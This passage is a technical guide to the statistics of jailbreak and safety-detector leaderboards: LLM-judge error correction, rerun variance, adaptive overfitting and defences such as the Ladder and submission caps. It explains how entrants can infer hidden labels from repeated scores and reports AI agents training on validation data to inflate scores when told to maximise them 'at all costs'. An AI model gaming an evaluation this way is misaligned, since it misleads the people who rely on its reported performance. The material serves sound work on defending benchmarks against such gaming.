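A detector leaderboard can compare answers with labels, but on a jailbreak leaderboard something has to read each response, and this is usually another language model. The grader's *sensitivity* is its recall for harmful responses, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it marks harmless. If the true attack success rate is θ, the grader will on average report

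p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

If a grader correctly labels 90% of successful attacks and 90% of failed ones, a defence that stops every attack still appears to let 10% through, and a true attack success rate of 90% appears as 82%. Grading errors therefore move both low and high rates toward the middle, which shrinks the gaps between entries.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for θ, a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978:

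θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people must label a *calibration set* of responses that the grader has also marked.

Suppose a grader marks 30 of 100 responses harmful. On a calibration set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, it gets 45 of each right. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.25.

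The correction removes the bias but adds variance. With m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

The first term, 0.0021, comes from the test set, and the other two, 0.0010 and 0.0001, come from the calibration set. Dividing their sum by J² = 0.64 gives a variance of 0.0050, and so a standard error of 0.071. The uncorrected rate of 0.30 has a smaller standard error, 0.046, but it estimates the wrong quantity. The 95% interval for the true rate is 0.11 to 0.39, or 0.10 to 0.39 with the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues use. In their simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate except at a few values of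 θ, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues used the same formula for BIRD. SALUS flagged 37.2% of the references. On the hand-checked sample, it caught 86% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. The corrected rate is (0.372 − 0.09)/(0.86 − 0.09) = 0.37, so the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

Calibrating a grader may be pointless for a single entry on a small test set. Labelling the 100 test responses by hand takes as much work as labelling the calibration set, and it gives a standard error of 0.043 instead of 0.071. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. Even with unlimited machine-graded responses, none of the graders gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on test responses.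 On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of response quality, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate.

A grader is more attractive when there are many entries, because one calibration set could serve them all. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the true rate differs between the calibration set and the test set. But it requires the grader to have the same sensitivity and specificity for every entry, which is doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that graders tend to favour outputs from their own model family and can prefer longer outputs or a particular style.

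*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly sharing can fail. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead on biology | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
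| Raw grades | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Corrected with one shared calibration set | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Corrected separately for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separately for each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error, and its interval still excluded the true difference by a wide margin. *PPI++* starts from each model's accuracy on a hand-labelled sample of its answers, then adds part of the difference between the grader's average mark on the test set and on that sample. When the grader is poor, it relies mostly on the hand labels, which makes it much more stable. Here it ranked the right model first, though its interval narrowly missed the true difference.

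Biology was an extreme case, and the low J values were a clear warning sign. On mathematics questions, the grader was better and the difference in J between the two models was within its margin of error. The models were nearly tied (+0.003), but the shared correction put the gap between them at −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore advises reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and not assuming that a small difference makes a shared correction safe.

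Running statistics directly on an LLM judge's raw grades is no safer. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software package evalstats, describes this as the status quo and argues against it. On a leaderboard with 100 responses per entry, the best use of human time is probably to grade the top few entries by hand and leave the rest to the LLM judge.

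### Repeated runs and different prompts

An entry built on a language model may answer the same transcript differently each time, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment as further causes. Let pᵢ be the probability that an entry gets example i right on any one run. The total variance of a single answer then has two parts:

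variance of pᵢ across examples + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The part between examples is there because some are harder than others. The part within examples is there because the entry is inconsistent. Averaging K runs on each of n examples gives

SE² = (between + within/K)/n.

More runs reduce only the within-example part of the variance, while more examples reduce both parts. Suppose A always gets 72 of the 100 transcripts right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 28, so its expected accuracy is 86%. The within-example part is 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.070, and the between-example part is 0.050. They add up to 0.120, which is 0.86 × 0.14, the variance in the ordinary formula for accuracy. An interval from a single run therefore already allows for both parts.

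| Examples | Runs of each | Standard error of A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.022 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.025 |

A common mistake is to run an entry several times and report the spread of its scores as the margin of error. This leaves out the variation between examples. An entry that always gives the same answers would have a reported margin of zero, even on a test of ten examples.

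Reruns help more with comparisons. Suppose B also has a 50% chance on the same 28 transcripts, and otherwise differs from A on only one, which A always gets right and B always gets wrong. They would disagree on about 15 transcripts in each run, as they did in the paired test. The standard error of the difference is 0.039 with one run each, 0.015 with ten and 0.010 with an unlimited number. With enough reruns, we could tell that A's whole advantage comes from one transcript, but we still wouldn't know how common such transcripts are in the population, so the winner would remain uncertain.

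Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for many thousands of pairs of models and found that the within part is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, the gap between a typical pair of models must be about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages over many runs. The balance depends on the settings, and on CRUXEval, another programming benchmark, the between part was larger when the models sampled their answers with little randomness. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so safety benchmarks may differ. Reruns also don't help with a conventional classifier that always gives the same answer.

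The choice of prompt is a separate source of error that the single-run interval leaves out. It affects all the examples together, so neither reruns nor a larger test set will average it away. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the sample questions in a prompt, trying 30 different ones. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. They could rank any of the three models first by choosing the character.

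Those figures are the gaps between the best and worst of 30 characters, some of which nobody would use, and the models date from 2024. But even a standard deviation of 0.03 between reasonable prompts would raise A's standard error from 0.035 to 0.046. To address this, organizers can score each entry with several prompts and average the results, or let entrants set their own prompt and treat it as part of the entry.

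### A model for all the levels at once

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's software for *hierarchical Bayesian models*, can estimate these parts together. In such a model, an entry's chance of success on a task depends on its overall ability plus adjustments for the topic and the task. The topic adjustments all come from a common distribution, and the data determine how wide it is.

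This helps most when some groups have very few examples. Say A gets all five transcripts about fraud right. Those five alone suggest an accuracy of 100%, but a hierarchical model also takes into account that A scores 86% overall and that accuracy usually varies only to a limited extent between topics. If that background carried as much weight as 20 transcripts, the estimate for fraud would be (5 + 0.86 × 20)/25 = 0.89. (HiBayES works with log-odds, so the arithmetic differs, but the effect is similar.) The estimate moves towards the average because five transcripts are weak evidence that A is more accurate on fraud than on other topics.

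The announcement of the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* describes three trials:

- For one model on several benchmarks of unequal size, it avoided the padding or discarding of data that conventional tests often require.
- For two models across many topics, it found differences similar to those from t-tests, with more detail about their uncertainty.
- On GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, it coped with tasks that models solved either every time or never, which simpler models fit badly.

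The second trial suggests that hierarchical models would add little for A and B, which each have one run on 100 unrelated transcripts. The models help when there are repeated runs, several topics or related tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with a bootstrap over whole groups. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit from extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

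Hierarchical models require more assumptions than simpler methods. NIST, the US standards agency, found that closely related models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods if they are well specified, and that analysts can check some of the assumptions. Three or four topics are too few to estimate reliably how much topics vary, so the result depends heavily on the prior. A hierarchical model also treats the labels as correct unless the analyst includes label errors in the model. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a model that does this for graders by estimating their biases and the entries' scores at the same time.

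### An order of checks

Errors in labels and grades come first, because reruns can't remove them and will only make a wrong answer look more precise.

1. Find the examples on which the leading entries disagree, and have two people relabel them without seeing any entry's answer. Checking only the examples that the leader lost would favour the leader. For A and B this means 15 transcripts. Relabel a random sample of the others too, to estimate the overall error rate.
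2. Decide how to score ambiguous verdicts before looking at the ranking. Report how many there are, and rank the entries again with ambiguous verdicts counted as safe and as harmful.
3. If a model does the grading, hand-label some responses from each leading entry and compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity across entries. If they differ, or if J is low, grade those entries by hand.
4. Run entries that give varying answers several times, with more than one reasonable prompt, and average the results for each example.
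5. Compute the intervals and paired comparisons from these averages. McNemar's test no longer applies, because an example can now be partly right, but the paired standard error and the bootstrap still work.

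## Limiting overfitting through repeated submissions

The intervals and tests in the earlier sections assume that entrants built their entries without seeing any scores from the test set. Most competitions break this assumption because they score every submission on the same public examples and let entrants try again. This leads to *adaptive overfitting*, in which scores on the reused examples rise because entrants adjust their entries to the feedback, while the true scores rise less or not at all.

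### How a score gives away labels

Organisers hide the test labels, but entrants can infer them from their scores. Suppose an entrant uploads A's answers, sees an accuracy of 0.86, changes one answer from harmless to harmful and resubmits. If accuracy rises to 0.87, the transcript is harmful, and if it falls to 0.85, the transcript is harmless. The entrant could also infer the label from F1, which would move from 0.860 to either 0.871 or 0.851. By changing one answer at a time, an entrant can work out all 100 labels from 100 submissions and get a perfect score on the next.

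It is more practical to check only the answers that the detector was least sure about. If five of the ten least certain answers are wrong, ten extra submissions will raise A's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.91 without improving it on new transcripts.

Most entrants aren't trying to extract labels, but ordinary tuning uses the same feedback. A team that tries thirty prompts and keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that just happen to suit these 100 transcripts.

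### A vote among random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far a score can rise without any knowledge of the task. A slightly stronger version of their demonstration, for 100 transcripts, goes like this:

1. Label all 100 transcripts by tossing a coin for each, and submit the result. Do this 100 times.
2. If a labelling scored below 50%, flip every answer in it, so that it would now score above 50%.
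3. For each transcript, take the majority vote of the 100 labellings, and submit that.

A random labelling of n examples gets n/2 of them right on average, and typically misses that number by √(n/(2π)) in one direction or the other. For n = 100 this is 4, so after step 2 each labelling is right on about 54 transcripts instead of 50. On any one transcript, each vote is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). With k labellings, the number of right votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn) on average, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. Dividing the average excess by the standard deviation gives the accuracy of the majority vote on the public examples:

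accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below x. With 100 submissions on 100 examples, this is Φ(0.80), or about 79%.

| Random submissions | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| 50 | 71% | 57% | 52% |
| 100 | 79% | 60% | 53% |
| 200 | 87% | 64% | 54% |
| 500 | 96% | 71% | 57% |

The vote would need about 183 random submissions to match A's accuracy of 86%. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 random labellings gives only about 62%, through the same kind of selection by luck that affects any ranking of fixed entries. The vote does much better because it uses the small amount of information in every score, not only the highest.

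Blum and Hardt's own version discards the labellings that score below half instead of flipping them, and would score about 71% with 100 submissions on 100 examples. They proved that the gain over guessing is of order √(k/n). They ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The public score became more inflated as submissions increased, but on the other 8,000 labels the vote was no better than guessing. The attacker doesn't need to know which examples are public.

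### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best. The score is a loss, here the share of wrong answers, so lower is better.

1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.05, and set the team's best loss to infinity.
2. Compute the new submission's loss on the public examples.
3. If it is lower than the best loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and show it. This becomes the new best loss.
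4. Otherwise, show the old best loss again.

If a team submits A first, the leaderboard shows its loss of 0.14 as 0.15. The next version must have a loss below 0.10 to change the displayed loss, so 90 right answers would leave it at 0.15, and 91 would change it to 0.10. Each team has its own Ladder, which works only if nobody opens several accounts. Organisers who doubt that teams will comply can instead run one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard.

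It is hard to choose a good step size before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a parameter-free version. It computes the standard deviation s of the per-example differences in loss between the new submission and the team's previous best. The leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest 1/n, only if the improvement is larger than s/√n. This threshold is the paired standard error, which was 0.039 in the comparison of A and B. If one team had submitted B and then A, the leaderboard would still show B's accuracy of 0.85, because A's gain of 0.01 is below the threshold.

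The parameter-free version works well against random labellings. Two random labellings disagree on so many examples that, on a test set of 100, each new score has to beat the last by about seven right answers. Someone who submits 100 random labellings will usually see only two or three different scores. Blum and Hardt simulated a version of the attack that used only the submissions that had improved the score. The resulting bias was still no larger than the best of the random labellings would get by luck alone.

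The parameter-free version is weaker against an entrant who makes very small changes, because s is small when two submissions are nearly identical. On 100 examples, correcting one wrong answer improves the loss by 0.01, which equals s/√n and so doesn't count. But correcting two improves it by 0.02 against a threshold of 0.014, so the leaderboard shows the new score. An entrant can still find wrong answers by changing answers two at a time. A fixed step of 0.05 doesn't have this weakness. Blum and Hardt acknowledge that the test in the parameter-free version is mainly a heuristic, since it doesn't account for the feedback or the number of tests.

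They also used the parameter-free Ladder to replay a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 public examples. In the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. On the public leaderboard, only fifth to seventh place changed. This competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm but doesn't show whether it reduces overfitting.

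### What the guarantee is worth on 100 examples

The proof for the fixed-step Ladder relies on counting. For an entry chosen without any feedback, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that the measured loss is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). Feedback breaks this, because the entry now depends on the test set. But it depends on the test set only through the scores that the entrant saw, and the Ladder can change its displayed score only about 1/η times. For k submissions, that leaves at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories of feedback. Each history leads to one particular next entry, so it is enough to multiply the failure probability for one entry by the number of histories. The displayed loss then differs from the true loss of the best entry so far by more than ε + η with probability at most

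exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4k/η) + 1).

With the best choice of η, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions k. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as √k. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can do better than order √(log(k)/n).

For 100 submissions on 100 examples, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) is 0.45, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Even with the most favourable η, about 0.21, the full formula gives a 95% guarantee only that the displayed loss is within 0.73 of the true loss. If the leaderboard showed A's loss of 0.14, the guarantee would allow a true loss anywhere from 0 to 0.87. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.10 would take about 34,000 examples, and 0.05 would take about 280,000.

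Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, get a better guarantee from a stricter version that answers each submission with a single bit, indicating whether it beat the previous best. If they stop after 50 submissions or seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories by the seventh improvement. This gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points on 5,000 examples, but the margin would be 33 points on 100 examples. Their sharper formula for accuracy helps somewhat, but with 100 examples, an accuracy of 0.86 at the seventh improvement would still guarantee only that the true accuracy is between about 0.55 and 0.99.

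These guarantees are worst-case, so they must hold even for entrants who use the feedback as cleverly as possible. The Ladder can still work well in practice on 100 examples, as it does against random labellings, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting a score on a test set that small.

The theorem also doesn't cover F1, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of per-example losses between 0 and 1, and F1 isn't such an average. The counting argument still applies, since organisers can multiply the number of histories by the failure probability of whatever F1 interval they use. But with 14 million histories, the interval would have to fail less than once in 280 million test sets. It is simpler to run the public leaderboard on accuracy, with the Ladder, and use F1 only for the final ranking.

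### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach and add random noise. Their algorithm, *Thresholdout*, lets analysts check an unlimited variety of ideas against a withheld set, called the holdout, as long as few of those ideas turn out to be overfitted. For a detector's accuracy it works as follows:

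1. Set a threshold T, such as 0.01, a noise level and a budget B.
2. Compute the submission's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If they differ by less than T plus some random noise, return the training accuracy. The entrant learns only that the two agree.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

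The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any single example in the holdout would hardly change the probability of any reported result. Entrants therefore can't learn much about individual labels, even by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting.

On small test sets, this guarantee is even less informative than the Ladder's. For 100 submissions, 95% confidence and a budget of one, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. With 100 examples, the smallest error bound it gives is 11.7, although the error cannot exceed 1. The constants are loose, as Dwork and colleagues partly acknowledge, but not loose enough to explain the more than ten-thousandfold gap between 100 examples and 1.4 million.

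Thresholdout is a good method for analysts with a very large holdout, but it also makes little sense in practice for a safety competition with 100 examples. A's accuracy on 100 transcripts has a standard error of 0.035, so with a threshold of 0.01, even a detector with no overfitting would use up part of the budget on about three in four submissions. A detector that has memorised its training data, as many do, would use up some of it on almost every submission.

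### Caps, rounding and delays

Most organisers use simpler measures. According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle mainly limits how often a team can submit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores.

A cap on submissions works best. With ten submissions on 100 examples, the random vote reaches only 60%. The cap should apply to the whole competition, because a daily limit of five still allows 100 submissions over twenty days. Even with a total cap of ten, an entrant can check the ten least certain answers.

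Rounding scores does little to stop an attacker who submits random labellings and combines them by vote. On 100 examples, accuracy is always a multiple of 0.01, so rounding to two decimals hides nothing. Rounding to one decimal gives most random labellings an uninformative score of 0.5, but about a third still score 0.4 or lower or 0.6 or higher. A vote that uses only those is right about 80% of the time, no worse than without rounding, because the scores that rounding hides were the least informative. Rounding does make it harder to test single answers. It also has little effect on honest entrants, since even a paired test can't confirm a gain of less than about 0.08 on a test set of this size.

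Delaying feedback, for example by releasing scores once a week, does almost nothing by itself. The random labellings don't depend on one another, so an attacker can submit all 100 in the first week and the vote in the second. A delay helps only if submissions are also capped in each round, and then it mainly reduces how often honest entrants can react to their scores. In theory, fewer rounds allow better accuracy. Blum and Hardt mention an algorithm whose error grows with the number of rounds r as √(r log(k)/n), but its proof relies on splitting the sample, and 100 examples are too few to split.

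| Measure | What an entrant can still learn from 100 public examples | Cost to honest entrants |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 submissions in total | Ten chosen labels, or a random vote at 60% | Few chances to find mistakes |
| Scores rounded to 0.1 | A random vote at about 80% from 100 submissions | Small gains are invisible |
| Scores released weekly, no cap | Everything, in two rounds | Slower work |
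| Ladder with a step of 0.05 | Only improvements of more than five right answers at a time | Small gains are invisible |
| Parameter-free Ladder | Pairs of corrected answers, but little from random labellings | Gains within one standard error are invisible |

For a contest with 100 public examples, I would combine a total cap of ten or twenty submissions with a fixed-step Ladder rather than rely on any one measure. This combination is easy to run and leaves very little to exploit. The contest would still need a final ranking on withheld examples, where the random vote would score about 50%.

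### Over a hundred Kaggle competitions

Evidence from real competitions is reassuring about the reliability of public leaderboards, at least for large test sets. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part for the public leaderboard and a private part for the final one. Entrants submit answers for both without knowing which is which. If they had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

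The researchers looked for overfitting in the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Across all submissions, public and private accuracy rose together in every competition but one. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four competitions with the most entries, public and private accuracy differed by about one percentage point at most, and one of the two visible differences was in the opposite direction from overfitting. The researchers also calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, most of all among the top submissions and least among each team's first submission. So there was probably some overfitting, but it was small.

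Averaged over all submissions, public accuracy exceeded private accuracy by more than two points in only five of the 34 competitions. Roelofs and colleagues list a likely cause for each:

| Competition | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the Human Brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people, with different people in each part |
| Review sentiment (Light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
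| ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Pieces of a time series, not split at random |
| Text or non-text images | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

The small competitions matter most here. Of the 32 accuracy competitions with known sizes, only six had 400 or fewer public examples, and three of those six are in the table, compared with two of the other 26. The finding that overfitting is rare therefore comes almost entirely from test sets much larger than those of safety competitions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation needs more research.

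The gaps in the small competitions aren't necessarily overfitting either. With 209 examples in each part, an entry with A's accuracy would show a difference of 0.034 between the parts, in either direction, by chance. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this difference, because they all share the same examples and an easy public part raises every public score. Roelofs and colleagues found that the gap shrank among the very best submissions in these competitions, where overfitting should have been worst. One competition with 1,770 submissions and only 50 public and 50 private examples shows no large gap. On sets this small, it is hard to tell overfitting from chance by comparing public and private scores.

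Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether limiting test set reuse makes machine learning more reliable. I think this goes too far, because the Kaggle competitions they studied already limited submissions. They found little overfitting under those limits, but their results can't show what would have happened without them.

In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2019), one referee suggested a more precise conclusion, that the evidence for overfitting is strong but its extent is mild. Another objected to setting aside competitions with non-random splits. In the brain competition, for instance, a model trained on some people has to work on others, as it would in real use, and in the referee's experience overfitting is worst in such cases. Safety detectors face a similar problem because they must recognise attacks that nobody had yet written when the organisers built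 the test set.

### Why there is so little overfitting

Bertran and colleagues review several explanations for why reusing test sets causes less overfitting than the theory predicts. These explanations differ in how far they apply to a small safety competition.

Mania and colleagues (2019) argued that similarity between models limits overfitting. Successive versions of an entry agree on most examples, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct attempts. If two versions of an entry differ on only four transcripts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.02, compared with 0.07 for two random labellings, so an entrant gains less from luck by picking the higher-scoring version. Similarity probably limits overfitting in safety competitions too, since many entrants start from the same few language models.

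Feldman and colleagues (2019) showed that attacks are less effective when there are many classes, because learning that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal which answer is right. A detector with two classes lacks this protection, because if "harmless" is wrong, the right answer must be "harmful".

Other explanations concern how analysts behave. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) modelled analysts who respond mostly to recent results or stay close to their starting point, and so exploit feedback less than an attacker would. Blum and Hardt add that an analyst who only checks whether a new version scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder.

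Bertran and colleagues favour an explanation based on description length. A successful method usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of model, an optimiser and a batch size. If a short message can describe the method to someone who has never seen the test set, the method can't contain much information about individual test labels.

### AI agents as entrants

As of 2026, AI agents can do much of a competition entrant's work, including writing the code, training models and deciding what to try next. An agent can go through several hundred versions of its solution to one task, so it could overfit much faster than a person.

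Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents based on Claude Opus, on eight tasks from sentiment classification to image generation. The agents could ask for scores on a validation set, and the researchers compared those scores with scores on another set the agents never saw. Both sets of scores rose together on all eight tasks. When the agents got only one bit of feedback per submission, they did as well or slightly better.

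To test their explanation, the researchers had another agent condense each method into a message of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from that message and the training data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

The results changed when the agents had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score "at all costs". For several tasks, the researchers also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation examples, and in 38 of 102 cases the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the model from a 128-token description. Flagging every case where the rebuilt model failed to match the original score caught all 38, with false alarms in 6 of the other 64.

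Organisers could use the same check on a winning entry, but 100 examples would be too few. A 5% drop in A's score is about four right answers, or roughly one standard error of a paired comparison, so luck would often decide the outcome. The reassuring results also come from much larger validation sets. The smallest in the ordinary runs had 5,000 examples, fifty times as many as A and B were tested on.

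*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) examines earlier reports that research agents overfit during long runs. In those studies, validation scores kept rising while test results levelled off or fell, and choosing the final submission by its test score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. But the agents had split the data and computed the validation scores themselves, so a lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor model look excellent.

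The team at Meta ran its own agent on 30 past Kaggle competitions, with and without a fixed evaluation. In the fixed evaluation, the system split the data once, hid the labels from the agent and computed every score itself. The agent's average position on the leaderboards, where 100 is first place, then rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. When the agent scored itself, its average position was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

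Choosing the final model on a separate, unused set made little difference, though it should have helped considerably if the agent had been overfitting to the fixed examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the evaluation had caused most of the earlier decline, but they don't rule out real overfitting as agents get more computing power. The lesson for organisers is to compute every score themselves, on one fixed split. That doesn't protect a small test set, because an agent that picks the best of several hundred versions on 100 examples is still selecting partly for luck.

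### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Developers can also select for luck before anything appears on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard.

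Each variant gets new votes, so no fixed test set is reused, but the winner's curse still applies because the published score is the highest of several. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

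How much a company gains from this is less clear. The paper gives the simulated advantage as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average. Larger gains would have to come from real differences between the variants. Choosing a variant that people actually prefer is legitimate, although companies without private testing don't get the same chance.

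Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They recommend that the Arena publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each company to a fixed number of private variants at a time, such as three.

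An organiser can enforce such rules only if it scores the submissions itself. When anyone can download a safety benchmark, a developer can test fifty variants on its own computers and report the one with the fewest unsafe responses. Neither a submission cap nor the Ladder algorithm can prevent this, so readers depend on the developer to disclose how many variants it tried.

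## Reading a change of order between the public and final leaderboards

The final leaderboard, computed on withheld data, rarely has exactly the same order as the public one. A large difference between the two orders is called a *shake-up*. It can be caused by overfitting among the leaders, noise in either ranking, or a difference between the two data sets. A shake-up alone therefore doesn't prove that the leaders overfitted, though people often treat it as proof.

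The possible causes of a change of order depend on how the organisers made the split. If they divide one test set at random, as Kaggle usually does, the two parts differ only by chance, so the possible causes are noise and overfitting. Other organisers collect the final data separately, sometimes from another source or a later period. This better tests whether an entry works on new cases, but it makes a change of order harder to interpret, because the new data may suit some entries better.

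### What noise alone does

Suppose the organisers randomly split 100 transcripts into 30 for the public leaderboard and 70 for the final one. The entries' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.02, and nobody has overfitted.

Each measured score includes some error that the entry doesn't share with the others. For A and B, the difference between their results on one transcript had a variance of 0.15, so each detector contributes about 0.075. Dividing by the number of transcripts gives an error variance of 0.0025 on the public part and 0.0011 on the final part. The variance of the true accuracies is only 0.02² = 0.0004. If s is the standard deviation of the true scores, v the error variance per example, and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the two parts, the expected correlation between public and final scores is

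s² / √((s² + v/n₁)(s² + v/n₂)) = 0.0004 / √(0.0029 × 0.00147) = 0.19.

The correlation rises quickly with more examples or a wider spread of ability:

| Standard deviation of true scores | 30 public, 70 final | 300 public, 700 final | 3,000 public, 7,000 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With a correlation of 0.19, two entries keep their public order on the final leaderboard only about 56% of the time. The final order puts the better of two entries ahead about 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the public order, so when the two leaderboards disagree about a pair, the final one is only slightly more likely to be right.

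The winner's curse also lowers the leaders' scores on the final part. With twenty entries, the public leader will be about 0.10 above the average on the public part. Only 14% of that lead is real on average (0.0004/0.0029), so the same entry should be about 0.014 above the average on the final part. Its score drops by almost 0.09 without any overfitting, and the last-place entry's score rises by the same amount. An organiser who looks only at the top of the table will see large drops even in an honest competition.

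### Telling the causes apart

The following checks need both scores for as many submissions as possible, including the bad ones.

1. Score the same submissions on both parts. If entrants can change their entries before the final test, the gap between the two scores will include their improvements.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the public and final scores. The usual choice is *Spearman's*, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on places instead of scores.
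3. Find out what noise alone would produce. Pool the public and final examples, divide them at random into parts of the original sizes, score every submission on both parts, and record the rank correlation and the mean gap. Repeat this several thousand times. If the real values fall within the middle 95% of the simulated ones, noise is a sufficient explanation.
4. Compare the mean public and final scores over all submissions, and not only over the leaders or each team's best attempt, which will fall back anyway. If the gap grows from each team's first submission to its last, overfitting is the likely cause.
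5. Score some fixed baselines on both parts. These are detectors that nobody adjusted to the public scores, such as the organisers' starter code. If they drop as much as the entries do, the final data are harder.

Someone who has only the published scores can do a rougher version of step 3. They first estimate how much the true scores vary by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the final scores. They then draw a true score for each entry, add random errors of the right size for each part, and compute the rank correlation, again repeating this several thousand times.

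| Cause | Mean gap over all submissions | Gap on fixed baselines | Which entries move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Within the range of the random splits | Also within that range | Leaders fall and the lowest entries rise |
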